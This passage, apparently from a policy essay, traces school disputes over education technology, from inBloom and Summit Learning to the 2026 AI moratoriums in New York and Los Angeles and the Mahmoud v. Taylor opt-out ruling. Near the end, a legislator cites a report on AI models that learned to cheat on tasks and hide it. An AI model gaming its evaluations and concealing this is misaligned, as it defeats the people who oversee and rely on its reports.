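New York had gone much further than the others. The state education department had designed its new data systems around inBloom, and districts had to take part to get their share of Race to the Top money. About 40 districts formally asked to leave anyway. The superintendent of Pearl River asked inBloom to delete the records of the district's 2,700 students, and inBloom refused because its agreement was with the state. Parents sued in November 2013 and lost the following February. But by then both the incoming mayor of New York City and the city's teachers' union opposed the project,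 and 50 Democrats in the state assembly had signed a letter against it. In March 2014 the legislature used a clause in the state budget to bar the state from sharing identifiable student data with a service like inBloom. The closure followed a month later.

So local control did not decide the most important case. A school board in Colorado could vote to end its own pilot, but boards in New York could only petition the state, which had signed on their behalf. Their complaints still had an effect because legislators heard them.

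### Why a few exits were enough

Much of inBloom's value depended on how many members it had, whereas a math app works as well in one district as in a hundred. Software companies would rebuild their products to connect to inBloom only if that opened a large market, and the companies that already managed student records did not want to give up control of those records. When members leave, the cost of running a secure store for millions of records also falls much more slowly than the membership.

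inBloom planned to charge $2 to $5 per student by 2015. If all 11 million students in the nine states had been on the platform, that would have raised between $22 million and $55 million. New York's 2.7 million students alone would have raised between $5.4 million and $13.5 million.

Each exit also put pressure on the remaining states. inBloom had presented its list of states as a sign of progress, so each departure made the news, and officials in the remaining states had to explain why they were staying. inBloom had to keep every state, even though its opponents could campaign in one at a time. If each of the nine states had a 90 percent chance of staying, whatever the others did, the chance that all nine would stay was 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. The real odds were worse because one exit made the next more likely.

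inBloom might have survived with a different design. James Peterson, the chief technology officer of the Bloomington schools in Illinois, urged inBloom to let members run their own copies. He recalled being told, "We're not going to have 50 instances of inBloom around the country." Members with their own copies could have left without damaging anyone else's, but they would have lost some of the savings from sharing one system.

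The protests explain why inBloom ended when it did, but it might have failed later even without them. A technical expert who had studied it closely told Bulger and colleagues that it was "already dying" because other companies would not commit to it. Control of the project had also passed through several organizations in four years.

### What replaced inBloom

Districts kept collecting the same records and sharing them with companies. When Jefferson County's board dropped inBloom, it told staff to keep building the dashboards that would show teachers their students' data. Stevenson expected to need at least six months to make a new plan. Elsewhere, districts bought closed commercial products one at a time.

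Those purchases attract less scrutiny because each is small. One company holds the reading scores and another the attendance records, so a parent who wants to object must first find out which companies hold which data. A school board can hear a complaint about one app without anyone reviewing all the apps together. If the parent wins, the vendor loses one customer and the rest are unaffected. Google can apparently do without some schools. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) describes how, in late 2026, the company was preparing to cut off its search engine from schools that refuse AI.

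inBloom did change the law. Between 2013 and early 2017, legislators introduced more than 400 state bills on student data privacy. Many became law, though a count of bills shows how much attention the issue got and little about how well the laws work. California passed the first such state law in 2014. New York began requiring a data privacy officer, a post that parents in Chicago asked school board candidates to support in 2026. Two industry and policy groups also drew up a Student Data Privacy Pledge, which had 323 signatories by January 2017. A New York Times reporter pointed out that the pledge had no means of enforcement and that some of the companies that signed it had security lapses.

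Bulger went further in a statement to Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom*. She said most platforms then in use would fail the tests critics had applied to inBloom, because they did not disclose how they used data, had unresolved security problems and could not exchange records with other products. This is an informed opinion, since the study did not audit those products, and it rests partly on claims about inBloom's security from people who had worked on it or with it. But it fits how the dispute went. inBloom published its plans and worked out its prices in public, which gave critics a lot to question, and private companies could avoid that by disclosing less.

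### Summit Learning, district by district

Summit Learning was a free package of online lessons, quizzes and teacher training. Summit Public Schools, a charter school network in California, developed it with engineers whom Mark Zuckerberg had assigned from Facebook. Zuckerberg's philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, had committed $99.1 million to it by 2019. In the original model, students worked through online material at their own pace for 16 hours a week and moved on when they got eight out of ten questions right on a quiz. Teachers were supposed to mentor each student every week and lead projects.

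Cheshire, Connecticut, introduced the Summit Personalized Learning Program in five schools in autumn 2017. Parents worried about how much time their children would get with teachers, and some of the online content was unsuitable. More than 450 people signed a petition to "Press Pause on Summit", according to *Two Districts Roll Back Summit Personalized Learning Program* (Schwartz, 2017). Parents also asked what would happen to students' data. Superintendent Jeffrey Solan said the contract barred Summit from selling it, but parents distrusted the contract because Facebook was involved. Some saw no reason to change how schools with an excellent reputation taught, according to *School ditches online learning program after parents revolt* (Melia, 2017). Solan suspended the program in December, blaming problems with the content and "misinformation within the community", and the district confirmed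 the next August that it would not return.

The dispute in Kansas lasted longer. McPherson and Wellington, small towns near Wichita, started using Summit in 2018 after the state chose them for a school redesign project. Many parents welcomed it at first. Then children complained of headaches and hand cramps, and some said their weekly mentor talks lasted two minutes or never happened (Bowles, 2019, *Silicon Valley Came to Kansas Schools. That Started a Rebellion*). A link in a history lesson led to a newspaper page with advertisements showing women in bikinis. In January 2019 about 50 students joined a walkout in McPherson, and Wellington high school students held a sit-in. Families put up yard signs, and about a dozen Wellington parents took their children out of the public schools.

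As in Kanawha County, some of the complaints were inaccurate. The New York Times linked a Wellington girl's epileptic seizures to her school's use of Summit, then corrected the article four days later. The school did not use the platform, though it did use some of the same web tools.

In a McPherson school district survey, 77 percent of the middle school parents who responded said they would prefer their child not to be in a Summit classroom. The students won only the right to opt out, according to *McPherson KS students join the rebellion vs Summit and depersonalized learning* (2019), from the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, which Haimson co-chairs and which campaigned against Summit. In Jefferson County, opponents who were probably a minority had ended a program. The number of objectors seems to have mattered less than who held the power to decide. Jefferson County's opponents had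 won the school board, and Cheshire's superintendent decided the fight was not worth continuing. McPherson's superintendent still supported the program and attributed its troubles to the "bumps in the road" that come with change.

Making a program optional can be a step toward ending it, as it was in Indiana, Pennsylvania. In December 2017 the school board there cut Summit from four subjects to two and decided that from the next school year sixth graders would use it only if their parents opted in. The board ended the program in 2019, after a university survey found that 70 percent of students wanted it dropped or made optional.

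The protests did not close Summit. About 330 schools were using it in December 2017, about 380 in spring 2019 and more than 300 in 2023, according to Barnum, in *Mark Zuckerberg tried to revolutionize American education with technology*. By 2018–19 one in four of the schools that had started the program had dropped it, but new schools more than made up for them. Cheshire's departure took nothing away from a school in Colorado, whereas a state's departure from inBloom would have taken something away from the other members. The bigger change came in 2023, when Summit's funder, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, laid off dozens of its education staff and planned to move Summit's main features to another company's platform. Protest may have influenced that decision, but so may the lack of evidence that Summit produced the large gains Zuckerberg had hoped for.

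### Two failures in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school district started giving out iPads in August 2013, with a math and English curriculum from the publisher Pearson already installed. It planned to pay for the program with bonds, according to Education Week (2015). The first phase cost about $61 million and reached 30,490 of the district's roughly 650,000 students, in 47 schools.

Students quickly found ways around the security settings to reach blocked websites. The bigger problem was how little teachers used the Pearson curriculum. *L.A. District Finds Use of iPad Curriculum Limited* (Education Week, 2014) reports that researchers from the American Institutes for Research, whom the district had hired to evaluate the program, visited 245 classrooms in spring 2014 and found one teacher using it. District staff had been so busy handing out devices that they paid little attention to how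 teachers would use them.

Critics had also questioned how the district chose Apple and Pearson. In August 2014 the district suspended its purchasing agreement with Apple. An FBI investigation into the contracts followed and ended without charges. Because of the suspension, teachers at 27 schools got iPads but their students did not, according to Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015) in *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*.

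The district gave up on buying one product for everyone, but not because parents objected. In the second year, Margolin and colleagues found that parents had few concerns, even about children taking the devices home, apart from who would pay for lost ones. The district kept buying technology. Nineteen high schools chose a device other than the iPad, and the district planned to hand out about 70,000 devices in 2015–16.

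The chatbot Ed was a much smaller purchase with a similar aim to inBloom's. Los Angeles agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million over five years for an assistant that could tell students and parents about grades and tests in several languages. It was also meant to bring together dozens of the district's digital tools, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). AllHere was inexperienced, and experts told Education Week (2024) that the district did not seem to have clearly defined the problem it wanted to solve.

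The district had already paid about $3 million when AllHere's collapse led it to switch Ed off in June 2024. Most schools did not yet have Ed, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) had trouble finding anyone who had used it. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September. In November federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors.

Parents and educators criticized the project publicly after the collapse, but the reports of its end mention no campaign that brought it down. Days after the shutdown, the school board approved plans for another AI-powered website. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, reportedly over the AllHere contract, and he resigned in June. He denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him by then, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) in *Lessons Learned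 About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*. In September the district blocked generative AI on students' devices, which surprised its own school board, as Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

The case of Ed also supports Bulger's point about small purchases. According to Keierleber's *Whistleblower* (2024), a former AllHere executive sent the district emails weeks before the collapse, warning that the chatbot broke basic student privacy rules. These were one man's allegations, but he had seen how the product worked, whereas inBloom's opponents had mostly warned about things that might happen. They still stopped a $100 million platform, while the contract for Ed, worth up to $6 million, ended only because the vendor ran into trouble.

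### What students may have lost

inBloom's supporters think its closure cost children something. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who worked in data science, had doubts at first but came to see the platform as a way to look at the records her children's school held. Many of the people Bulger and colleagues interviewed believed that the commercial products that filled the gap were less secure and less effective than inBloom might have been, as Herold (2017) summarized in *New Autopsy of inBloom Re-ignites Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*. Haimson told Herold that this argument assumes what it should prove. She wanted evidence that sharing data on this scale improved learning before anyone did it.

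Evidence from similar systems supports her claim about learning. New York City had spent $80 million on ARIS, a data system that Wireless Generation helped to build, and in 2012 the city's comptroller found that many teachers and principals were using other systems instead of or alongside it. Los Angeles teachers mostly ignored the curriculum on their iPads. inBloom might have done better, but a new dashboard would probably have changed less in the classroom than its designers expected.

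The supporters' argument about security is stronger. Parents objected to one company holding their children's records, but vendors still hold those records, now spread over many contracts. Bulger and colleagues leave open whether the records are any safer.

It is harder to judge what Cheshire's students lost, because Summit paid Harvard researchers to design a study of its program and then declined to take part. Its defenders rely on weaker evidence. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Summit Learning* describes a 2022 survey in which 82 percent of teachers using the program said it improved academic results, but the survey could not include schools that had already dropped it. The initiative also cites Prairie Heights, a Colorado middle school that went from the state's second-lowest rating to its highest after a year with Summit. But the school was also training its teachers and trying to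 improve its culture that year, and the initiative, which funded Summit, chose the example. Some children liked the program. A McPherson school board member said his 14-year-old daughter felt self-directed, and an opt-out let students like her continue, which a ban would not have done.

The iPad plan had the clearest fairness argument in its favor. The journalist Dobuzinskis reported that Superintendent John Deasy called it a civil rights initiative because many of the district's students were poor. Most American districts did not give every student a device until the pandemic, so Los Angeles could have been years ahead. Teachers did little new with the first iPads, so students in the 27 schools that missed out probably lost internet access more than better lessons.

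Small districts may have lost the most from inBloom's closure, because they have much less money and staff than large ones to build a replacement. Chicago could turn the platform down and build its own, but Everett, Massachusetts, which had just finished its pilot, had only 6,700 students.

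## How school districts restricted AI in 2026

Leonie Haimson, who led New York's campaign against inBloom, spent the spring of 2026 campaigning against AI in the city's schools. On September 2, after six months of public argument, the mayor announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, which gave her side much of what it wanted. Los Angeles disclosed a broader moratorium the same day. School board members there learned at a committee meeting that district staff had already put it in place.

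### New York's March draft

On March 24, New York City Public Schools (2026) published guidance that sorted AI uses into green, yellow and red. Green covered low-risk staff work such as brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of routine messages. Yellow uses needed a professional's review. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (BetaNYC, 2026), a civic technology group's history of the policy, gives the examples of looking for trends in student data and adapting materials for students with disabilities. The district prohibited red uses, which included grading, counseling, monitoring behavior and writing support plans for students with disabilities.

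The draft gave little guidance on students' use of AI. Mills Rodrigo notes that almost everything a student might do with it fell under yellow, so individual teachers would decide. The draft had no rule for homework and did not distinguish between a first grader and a high school senior. BetaNYC's claim that the draft "restricted nothing" is nearly right about students but too strong overall, because most of the red list is still in force.

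Critics also objected to how the district had written the guidance. Officials credited an internal task force, a working group on data privacy, and an advisory council that included industry leaders. According to BetaNYC, Google and OpenAI were on the council. Haimson, who sits on the chancellor's privacy working group, said that officials had promised its members a say several times and then not given them one (NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026)). Both accounts could be true, since officials may have consulted the privacy group early on and never shown it the final text. But parents who heard that officials had consulted Google and not the privacy group would have had reason to distrust the guidance.

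The district gave the public 45 days to comment, until May 8.

### A school withdrawn and a contract rejected

Instead of an elected school board, New York City has a Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on contracts and on opening and closing schools. The mayor appoints most of its members. On April 29, the panel was due to vote on Next Generation Technology High School, which would have opened in Manhattan with about 100 ninth graders and taught them to be "ethical users of AI." Two weeks before the vote, protesters delivered a petition to City Hall asking for a two-year moratorium, signed by more than 2,200 people (Bamberger, in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*).

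Chancellor Kamar Samuels withdrew the proposed AI high school two days before the vote. Gregory Faulkner, who chaired the panel, said he did not believe any of its 22 members would have voted for it, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The opposition was only partly about AI. Faulkner said he would have voted against the school because it would have selected its students. Samuels said a significant number of families had applied, so the school had supporters, though Faulkner heard from few of them.

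Although the meeting's agenda was largely about budgets, more than 100 people testified over nearly seven hours, and most of them opposed any AI in the classroom, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. One mother said the city would not tell her which applications her children were using. Naveed Hasan, a panel member who had supported the AI high school, said he now favored a two-year moratorium.

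Of the 30 contracts before the panel that night, three were for educational technology. The panel rejected one, from Age of Learning, whose software teaches reading and math to children in prekindergarten through second grade, although a company representative had assured members that teachers could turn the software off at any point. The panel approved $500,000 for Kaplan, which had recently added AI to its test preparation products, even though speakers had brought up a data breach at the company that affected 1.4 million people.

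The rejected product may have contained less AI than its opponents thought. According to a description quoted by Haimson, the contract included no AI products, only an optional feature that could generate recommendations from student results with the names removed. Haimson doubted that a company could personalize lessons without knowing who the students were. The panel had little help judging such a claim. Faulkner told Chalkbeat that members had received no briefings on AI research, and that he was concerned about a moratorium but did not know enough about the technology.

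### From the draft to a moratorium

The panel could block a purchase or a new school, but the chancellor wrote the policy and answered to the mayor. On May 26 the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded, "We missed the mark", and promised tighter limits for the youngest children (Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026)). In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members wrote to ask for an immediate pause, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Officials postponed the final guidance, which was due that month, citing nearly 6,500 comments on the draft and a "shifting national conversation", Chalkbeat reported. In July Samuels asked principals to stop buying software until the guidance was ready (Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026)).

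The draft drew many comments for one of its kind, but fewer than one for every 100 students. People who comment on drafts usually dislike them, so the count shows how strongly opponents felt but not how many parents agreed with them. Still, the evidence that protest changed the policy is unusually good. The chancellor acknowledged it, officials gave the comments as a reason for the delay, and the rules for young students went from almost nothing to a ban.

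Mayor Zohran Mamdani said when he announced the result on September 2 that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026)). The Tennessee trial of Khan Academy, published weeks earlier, is at most a partial exception, because the AI may have contributed nothing to the gains.

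For the 2026–27 school year, children from programs for two-year-olds through eighth grade may not use software with generative AI that responds to students. The city bars companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade. In high school it allows three things:

- two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and what can go wrong with it, which every student must take
- AI tools in career and technical courses, with a teacher supervising
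- five pilot products, for at most 50,000 students and five classes per school

*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) describes the 50,000 students who could take part in the pilots as about 5 percent of enrollment. *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (Chalkbeat, 2026) puts them at about 17 percent of high school students, which better shows how common the pilots could become in the grades that have them.

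The city also said it would discontinue more than 38 programs already in use or disable their AI features. One is the reading tutor Amira, which 222 of the city's schools were using. Another is from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which publishes the most popular of the three elementary reading programs the city requires schools to choose from. The publisher replied that the program had no AI for students to use. Officials had not published the list of products when they announced the ban, eight days before school started, so principals could not yet check whether their schools' programs were on it.

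The moratorium coalition had wanted the halt to cover every grade. Asked why the city had chosen one year and not two, Mamdani said the city wanted time to evaluate the results and would extend the policy if they justified it. Kelly Clancy, who founded Parents for A.I. Caution, thought the ban might be less strict than it looked. BetaNYC lists centrally approved programs, such as e-books and coding software, as exempt from the moratorium, but New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* applies that exemption to the screen time limits, which the city introduced with the AI rules.

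### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school board approached AI through screen time. By late April it had passed a resolution to limit computer use in schools. In June it voted unanimously for a policy that kept students off screens until second grade and gradually allowed more time after that. It had not voted on new rules for AI.

On September 2, three of the seven school board members held the first meeting of a committee on AI. The chief academic officer and the head of technology told them that generative AI was off limits to all students on district devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators had made that decision on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy still applied, which let older students use AI after lessons on using it responsibly. Nick Melvoin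 did not object to the moratorium but said he was somewhat uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board."

Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to demand a moratorium, had to rewrite their speeches. One parent, Bridie Lee, said that perhaps their work was done. In mid-November, though, the district announced a survey of parents, students and staff to help it decide how schools should use AI (Yu 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). Los Angeles began consulting the public two and a half months after it disclosed the restriction, whereas New York had consulted first.

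The two moratoriums differ in scope as well:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, through eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| High school students | Limited use in pilots and career courses | No generative AI on district devices |
| What the rule covers | Classroom software with generative AI for students | Devices the district owns |
| Staff use of AI | Allowed for planning, not for grading | Allowed on district devices |
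| Length | 2026–27 school year | The current school year, or "until further notice" |
| Who imposed it | The mayor and the chancellor he appointed | Senior administrators |

### Who decides

New York gave residents many more chances to affect the decision than Los Angeles did, even though Los Angeles has an elected school board and New York does not. New Yorkers could comment on a draft, testify before the panel and lobby council members. Protesters also had a single official to persuade, because the mayor controls the schools. MORE-UFT, a caucus of the city's teachers' union that belongs to the moratorium coalition, calls mayoral control undemocratic but pressed Mayor Mamdani to use it to impose a two-year halt.

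The Los Angeles board had some part in its district's decision. Boards normally set a direction and leave the details to staff, and the unanimous vote to limit screens showed administrators which way members leaned. None of the members quoted in reports of the meeting wanted the block lifted. But a limit on screen time differs from a ban on one kind of software. A student could use a laptop for only 20 minutes a day and spend all that time with a chatbot, or write essays on it all morning without any AI.

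A staff decision is also easy to undo, as both cities' short-lived ChatGPT bans showed. The Los Angeles administrators could remove the block the way they installed it, and board members might again hear about it afterwards. A board vote would require members to give their reasons in public, and a later board would have to vote to reverse the policy.

In both cities, officials decided with little knowledge of what students were already using. New York had asked its schools about their AI use but declined to release the answers. A reporter at the September press conference said the district had had no list of products earlier in the summer. Mamdani replied that the city had now cataloged the ones it would discontinue and the five it would allow. That catalog would not show a parent what a particular school had been using.

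### Other ways to limit AI

Districts can restrict AI in several ways, including a moratorium on purchases. Portland paused purchases pending an inventory, which New York had lacked. New York's pause lasted nearly two months. After it ended, requests for educational technology under $25,000, which principals can buy directly from a vendor, had to pass an extra review by the technology, legal and contracts offices. A purchasing pause is easy to impose and doesn't disrupt lessons already under way. But because it covers only new purchases, it doesn't affect products that schools have already bought or that teachers use for free.

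San Diego allows only the AI tools on an approved list, as New York does for its high school pilots. How much protection such a list gives depends on what reviewers check. New York's standard review covers data privacy and security. The district says it still has to build the capacity to judge bias and whether a tool helps students learn, so a product could pass the standard review without anyone checking whether it works.

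Other districts began by asking residents. Orange County, Florida, surveyed 5,800 parents. The school board then took its AI policy off the April agenda, according to Hoodline's *Orange County School Board Hits Pause on Student AI Rules* (2026). It had planned a workshop for April 28 and a tentative final vote on May 12, and officials set no new dates at the time. Teachers there had to wait longer for rules because the district had asked parents. Anne Arundel County, Maryland, held community meetings. Neither method commits the board to anything, but a survey reaches parents who would not attend a meeting, and a meeting lets people explain their views and question staff.

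Seattle limited AI use but did not declare a moratorium, and Katy's ban stops at sixth grade. Limits by grade or by use let a district treat an AI math tutor for teenagers differently from a chatbot for six-year-olds. They also need more explaining, since teaching thousands of teachers which uses are acceptable is harder than blocking a website on every device.

### Review committees, restricted shelves and opt-outs

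School boards settled many earlier disputes over books without banning the books or keeping them for everyone. Some appointed a review committee, as Kanawha County did in 1974. Some moved a book to a restricted shelf, where students needed a parent's permission to borrow it. Others kept the book in class and excused children whose parents objected.

Appointing a committee gives officials more time to decide, but they can ignore its advice. In Cedarville, Arkansas, a review committee voted unanimously to keep the Harry Potter books in school libraries, but in 2002 the board voted 3–2 to require parental permission anyway. A federal judge ordered the books back onto the open shelves the next year because the restriction violated students' First Amendment rights. New York's equivalent is the Technology in Schools Coalition, a group of students, educators, parents, officials, advocates and experts.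 It will recommend a policy in April 2027, which the mayor and chancellor can accept or reject. Its members already disagree. Assembly member Robert Carroll has introduced a bill much like the city's policy, while Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, wants high school students to have more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools.

New York's high school pilots work rather like a restricted library shelf, since older students can still use AI under supervision. A student who wanted unrestricted access would probably have a weaker legal case than the readers in Cedarville, because courts have given students some protection against schools removing library books for their ideas, but they give schools wide latitude over what to use in lessons.

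New York also considered opt-outs. At the April meeting, according to Haimson, panel member Debra Altman suggested a resolution like the one in Los Angeles, which would limit computer use and might let parents withdraw their children. An opt-out lets families who want a product keep it, but the others have to find out that it is in use, which New York parents said they could not do, and then single out their own child. The city promises in its policy to notify families whose children are in a pilot class, but the page for parents mentions no right to decline.

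### *Mahmoud v. Taylor*

One group of parents now has a constitutional right to an opt-out. The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with LGBTQ characters to its elementary English lessons in 2022. At first, schools told parents in advance and excused children whose families objected. The board ended the practice in March 2023, saying that the absences were hard to manage and that leaving the room could stigmatize classmates whose families resembled those in the books. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued to get the opt-out back, but did not ask the court to remove the books.

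Two lower courts declined to order the board to restore the opt-out while the case went on. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the parents. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which had let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Following *Yoder*, the Court first considered whether the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs that parents were trying to pass on. The majority thought they did, because the books presented particular views of marriage and gender as worth celebrating, the children were very young, and the board had suggested ways for teachers to respond to pupils who disagreed.

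Once parents show such a burden, the board must meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It must prove that its policy serves a compelling interest and restricts religious practice no more than necessary. Montgomery County failed because it excused students from other lessons, including sex education, and so could not show that excusing them from these lessons was unworkable. The Court ordered the board to notify the parents of these lessons and excuse their children from them while the case continued. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that parents could object to a great many lessons on religious grounds and that schools would struggle to accommodate them all.

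*Mahmoud* also undercuts a 1987 ruling on textbooks, in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim by fundamentalist parents in Hawkins County, Tennessee, who wanted their children excused from a reading series. The court reasoned that reading about an idea does not force a child to accept it. The *Mahmoud* majority did not think that answered the parents' objection, at least for young children and for lessons that take a side.

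Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on why a parent objects. A religious mother whose seven-year-old uses a chatbot that will discuss anything could argue that the child may ask it whether God exists or who is allowed to marry, and that it will answer in a friendly, confident voice with no teacher listening. Her claim would resemble the one about the storybooks in some ways, but it would be harder to prove. The justices could read the storybooks, whereas she would have to produce transcripts and persuade a court that the district's version of the chatbot was likely to give her child similar answers. Neutral answers, such as descriptions of what different religions teach, would weaken her claim, and it would probably fail if the program only corrected fractions.

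Other parents might object on religious grounds to AI itself, whatever its answers. A family could believe that children should learn about right and wrong only from people. *Yoder* supports such an objection better than *Mahmoud* does, because the Amish objected to the effect of a whole environment on their way of life, not to particular passages in a book. But the Amish had a settled religious community with centuries of practice behind it, and courts have been cautious about extending *Yoder* to families without one. Such a claim still has a better chance than it did before 2025, because the majority in *Mahmoud* read *Yoder* more broadly than lower courts had.

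Most objections in New York and Los Angeles concerned lost thinking skills, screen time, data collection and company profits. The ruling does not help parents with those objections, because it rests on the free exercise of religion. Federal appeals courts have generally held that parents' broader right to direct their children's upbringing does not let them choose which parts of a public school's curriculum their child receives. Parents with secular reasons are better off with a state opt-out law like Oklahoma's, or with a board that allows opt-outs voluntarily.

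Even a parent who won would get only notice and the right to excuse their own child. Alito wrote that a board may not escape its duty by designing a curriculum that makes opt-outs cumbersome, which could weaken a district's argument that it cannot excuse one student from software everyone uses. But the vendor often designs the AI product, so a court would have to decide whether buying it makes the district responsible for the design. A district that switches features on and off by grade, as New York plans to, would have trouble claiming that it has no control over the software.

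### The case against bans

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York antipoverty charity, called the city's one-year ban through middle school the wrong decision. He said educators were using AI to create lessons that parents could use at home and to give students faster feedback. The ban still allows the first use, because teachers may use AI for planning. Students do lose the faster feedback if it comes from a program they use themselves. Buery also said, inaccurately, that the ban had no exceptions.

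The exceptions matter most to students with disabilities, and about one in five New York students has a special education plan. Federal law requires a school to provide any technology named in an IEP or a 504 plan, regardless of the city's AI policy. Mamdani's education adviser, Ailish Brady, gave the example of students with ALS or severe cerebral palsy who write whole papers with eye-tracking software. The city said students could also keep using tools outside a formal plan if they needed them to take part in class.

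The exemption protects students who already have a plan but not those without one. A child with undiagnosed dyslexia, or one whose evaluation is months away, has no plan to rely on. Such children were among the most likely to benefit from a reading tutor available to everyone. Brady suggested that staff who thought another tool would help could raise it with the school's special education coordinator, but that depends on someone noticing the child's need. An exemption can also single out a student. When the whole class uses a program that reads aloud, nobody can tell who needs it, but under a ban only a child with a disability has it.

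The rule for English learners is vaguer. The official example is a district-made app that translates between teachers, students and parents. The policy also promises access to "other necessary tools" without listing them. A student who recently arrived from Ecuador might want a chatbot to explain a science worksheet in Spanish and answer follow-up questions. A translation app could put the worksheet into Spanish but might not explain it. The policy doesn't make clear whether the chatbot counts as necessary, and cautious principals will probably assume that it doesn't.

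Both cities' bans cover only the schools' own programs and devices. New York's March draft avoided the question of students using AI to write essays at home, which Chalkbeat called the biggest one on many teachers' minds, and the September policy adds little. A critic could reasonably say that the city has removed AI only from the setting where adults supervise students, while leaving it available where nobody does. Supporters answer that schools control only what happens in school, and that a child who can already write is better able to resist a chatbot at home. Either side could be right, and Mamdani's promised study of the results will not settle the question unless somebody also measures what students do outside school.

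The planned evaluation is the weakest part of New York's policy. The recommendations are due in April 2027, about seven months after classes began and before the school year ends. Apart from the exemptions, students through eighth grade will not use generative AI in class, so the city will get no evidence about whether it helps or harms them. The city could measure changes in test scores or behavior, but it introduced screen limits at the same time and could not separate their effects from those of the AI restrictions.

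High schools will supply some information. Any of them may apply for a pilot, but the district will consider applications case by case rather than by lottery, so comparing the chosen schools with the rest would be misleading. Students will also spend little time on the products. A student who uses Edia, the math product, for 20 minutes a week will spend about 12 hours on it in a 36-week school year. The district says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan."

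Even so, the moratorium is not a mistake, because the Tennessee gains were small enough for most children to wait a year. Jo Anne Simon, a state assembly member who has taught deaf students, backed the policy and its exemptions for students with disabilities and English learners. She also cited a report involving OpenAI and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on how models had learned to cheat and hide it. She worried that schools cannot yet be confident in how these systems behave, a concern that a better trial of test scores would not address.

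### How common restrictions are

Restriction was still the exception among American districts in the fall of 2026. Mills Rodrigo wrote in September that most districts had avoided banning AI, and that New York and Los Angeles were stricter than most. The two moratoriums together cover about 980,000 of the country's roughly 49 million public school students, or about 2 percent. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) describes growing public concern, but also districts asking for more resources to use AI safely and successfully, so those districts probably plan to keep using it.

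As with the older disputes, news coverage overrepresents the districts that acted. It also misses restrictions that districts don't announce. Los Angeles announced its restriction only when a committee happened to meet. State deadlines for AI policies, such as Ohio's in July, will make more local rules visible, but a district can comply with a permissive policy, so the number of policies will not show how many districts restrict AI.

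Other countries can set one rule nationwide. BetaNYC points to Norway, which keeps AI almost entirely out of classrooms before age 13, allows supervised use from 14 to 16, and teaches older students to use it deliberately. In the United States, families who disagree with their district's rule can at least look for another district. Districts can also try different rules in the same year, which is useful only if somebody compares the results.

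New York and Los Angeles were both still gathering opinions in late 2026. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported mixed reactions in Los Angeles from education experts and students. Neither city can expect to lift its limits as quietly as it dropped its ChatGPT ban in 2023. New York's moratorium coalition, which did not exist then, has since gathered more than 4,000 petition signatures and wants the next policy to cover high schools.

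## What happens after the vote, in classrooms and at vendors

After a school board votes, teachers still decide how to handle a lesson in class, and students carry phones that the district does not control. Vendors can change a product or its terms of supply long after the vote. Political scientists have measured how far biology teachers depart from the official position on evolution, and in November 2026 Google showed how much a vendor can change after a district has decided.

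### Evolution after the court rulings

Under long-settled federal court rulings, school boards may not ban the teaching of evolution or add creationism or intelligent design to the curriculum, as *An Evolving Controversy* (Berkman and Plutzer 2012) explains. Dover's board tried to add intelligent design in 2004 and lost at trial. In 2007, less than two years after the trial, Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer of Penn State surveyed a nationally representative sample of 926 public high school biology teachers about what they taught.

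Berkman and Plutzer summed up the result in the title of a short 2011 article in *Science*, *Defeating creationism in the courtroom, but not in the classroom*. About 28 percent of the teachers consistently followed the National Research Council's recommendation to present the evidence that evolution occurred and use evolution as the theme that ties the course together. About 13 percent spent at least an hour presenting creationism or intelligent design in a positive light. Berkman and Plutzer called the rest the "cautious 60 percent".

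Penn State's *High school biology teachers reluctant to endorse evolution in class* describes how these teachers avoided controversy. Some taught evolution as if it applied only to molecules and left out how one species gives rise to another. Some told students they didn't have to believe in evolution as long as they knew it for the test. Many presented every position, scientific or not, and let students make up their own minds. Berkman and Plutzer thought these teachers might do more to hold back scientific literacy than the open creationists, because there were so many more of them.

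Few of the cautious teachers would have seemed to be breaking the rules. Only 1 percent of the whole sample left out general evolutionary processes, so a board that asked whether its schools taught evolution would almost always have been told that they did.

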